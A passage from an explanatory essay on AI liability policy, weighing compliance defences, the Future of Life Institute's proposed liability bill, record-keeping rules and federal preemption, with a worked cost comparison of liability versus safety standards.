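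In the negligence example, C buys advanced care only if it thinks it has at least a 27% chance of being held liable with basic care. If complying with a basic standard is a complete defence, that chance falls to zero and C stops at basic care. C also stops there if compliance creates a presumption in its favour that victims can overcome less than 27% of the time. If compliance is only evidence, C has more reason to exceed the standard.

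Supporters of a compliance defence argue that it is unfair to punish a company that followed the rules, and that a clear standard lets companies plan. These arguments are strong if the rules require all the care the regulator wants. They are much weaker for transparency laws such as California's, because a developer can publish a poor safety plan and still comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to its catastrophe bill, takes the third approach. Under the bill, compliance with a regulation or industry standard "does not by itself defeat liability". Courts would consider a developer's testing, security and controls when deciding whether its model was defective. The bill also applies to developers below the compute threshold if their models are dangerous enough, so it would cover the company that copied a larger model.

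Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This is one way regulation can strengthen liability, because victims often can't prove their case without the company's records. The rule would also make avoiding tests riskier for developers, although a bad test result could still help victims win.

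### Removing liability without replacing it

Congress can override state law, including the tort law that victims would use against AI developers. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A similar ban would probably block state laws based on the Future of Life Institute's bills. Congress could also block ordinary tort claims, as it did for many claims against gun makers.

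The case for a single federal rule is that AI services cross state lines, so one state's courts could change what developers offer everywhere. Ball warns that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month in its competition with China. But Ball wants developers to earn protection from lawsuits through certification, and a ban on lawsuits alone would require nothing from them.

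When the law limits liability, it matters what replaces it, as medicine shows. The Supreme Court has held that federal approval of a medical device can block state lawsuits over it, but the Court allowed a lawsuit over an approved drug. When approval prevents patients from suing over a device, a regulator has at least reviewed it before sale, whereas American law requires no such approval for AI models.

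Whether a federal standard is a fair exchange for liability depends on how strict it is and how well liability was working. For the three developers, the total costs to society are:

| Rule | Liability would cover 40% of harm | Liability would cover 15% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No liability and no standard | $410m | $410m |
| Liability alone | $200m | $280m |
| Basic standard, no liability | $265m | $265m |
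| Basic standard plus liability | $185m | $265m |
| Advanced standard, with or without liability | $221m | $221m |

If victims can collect for 40% of the harm, even the advanced standard is a poor replacement for liability. If they can collect for only 15%, replacing liability saves $59 million with the advanced standard and $15 million with the basic one. Keeping liability alongside the advanced standard would not change how much care these developers take, but it would compensate some victims and raise legal costs.
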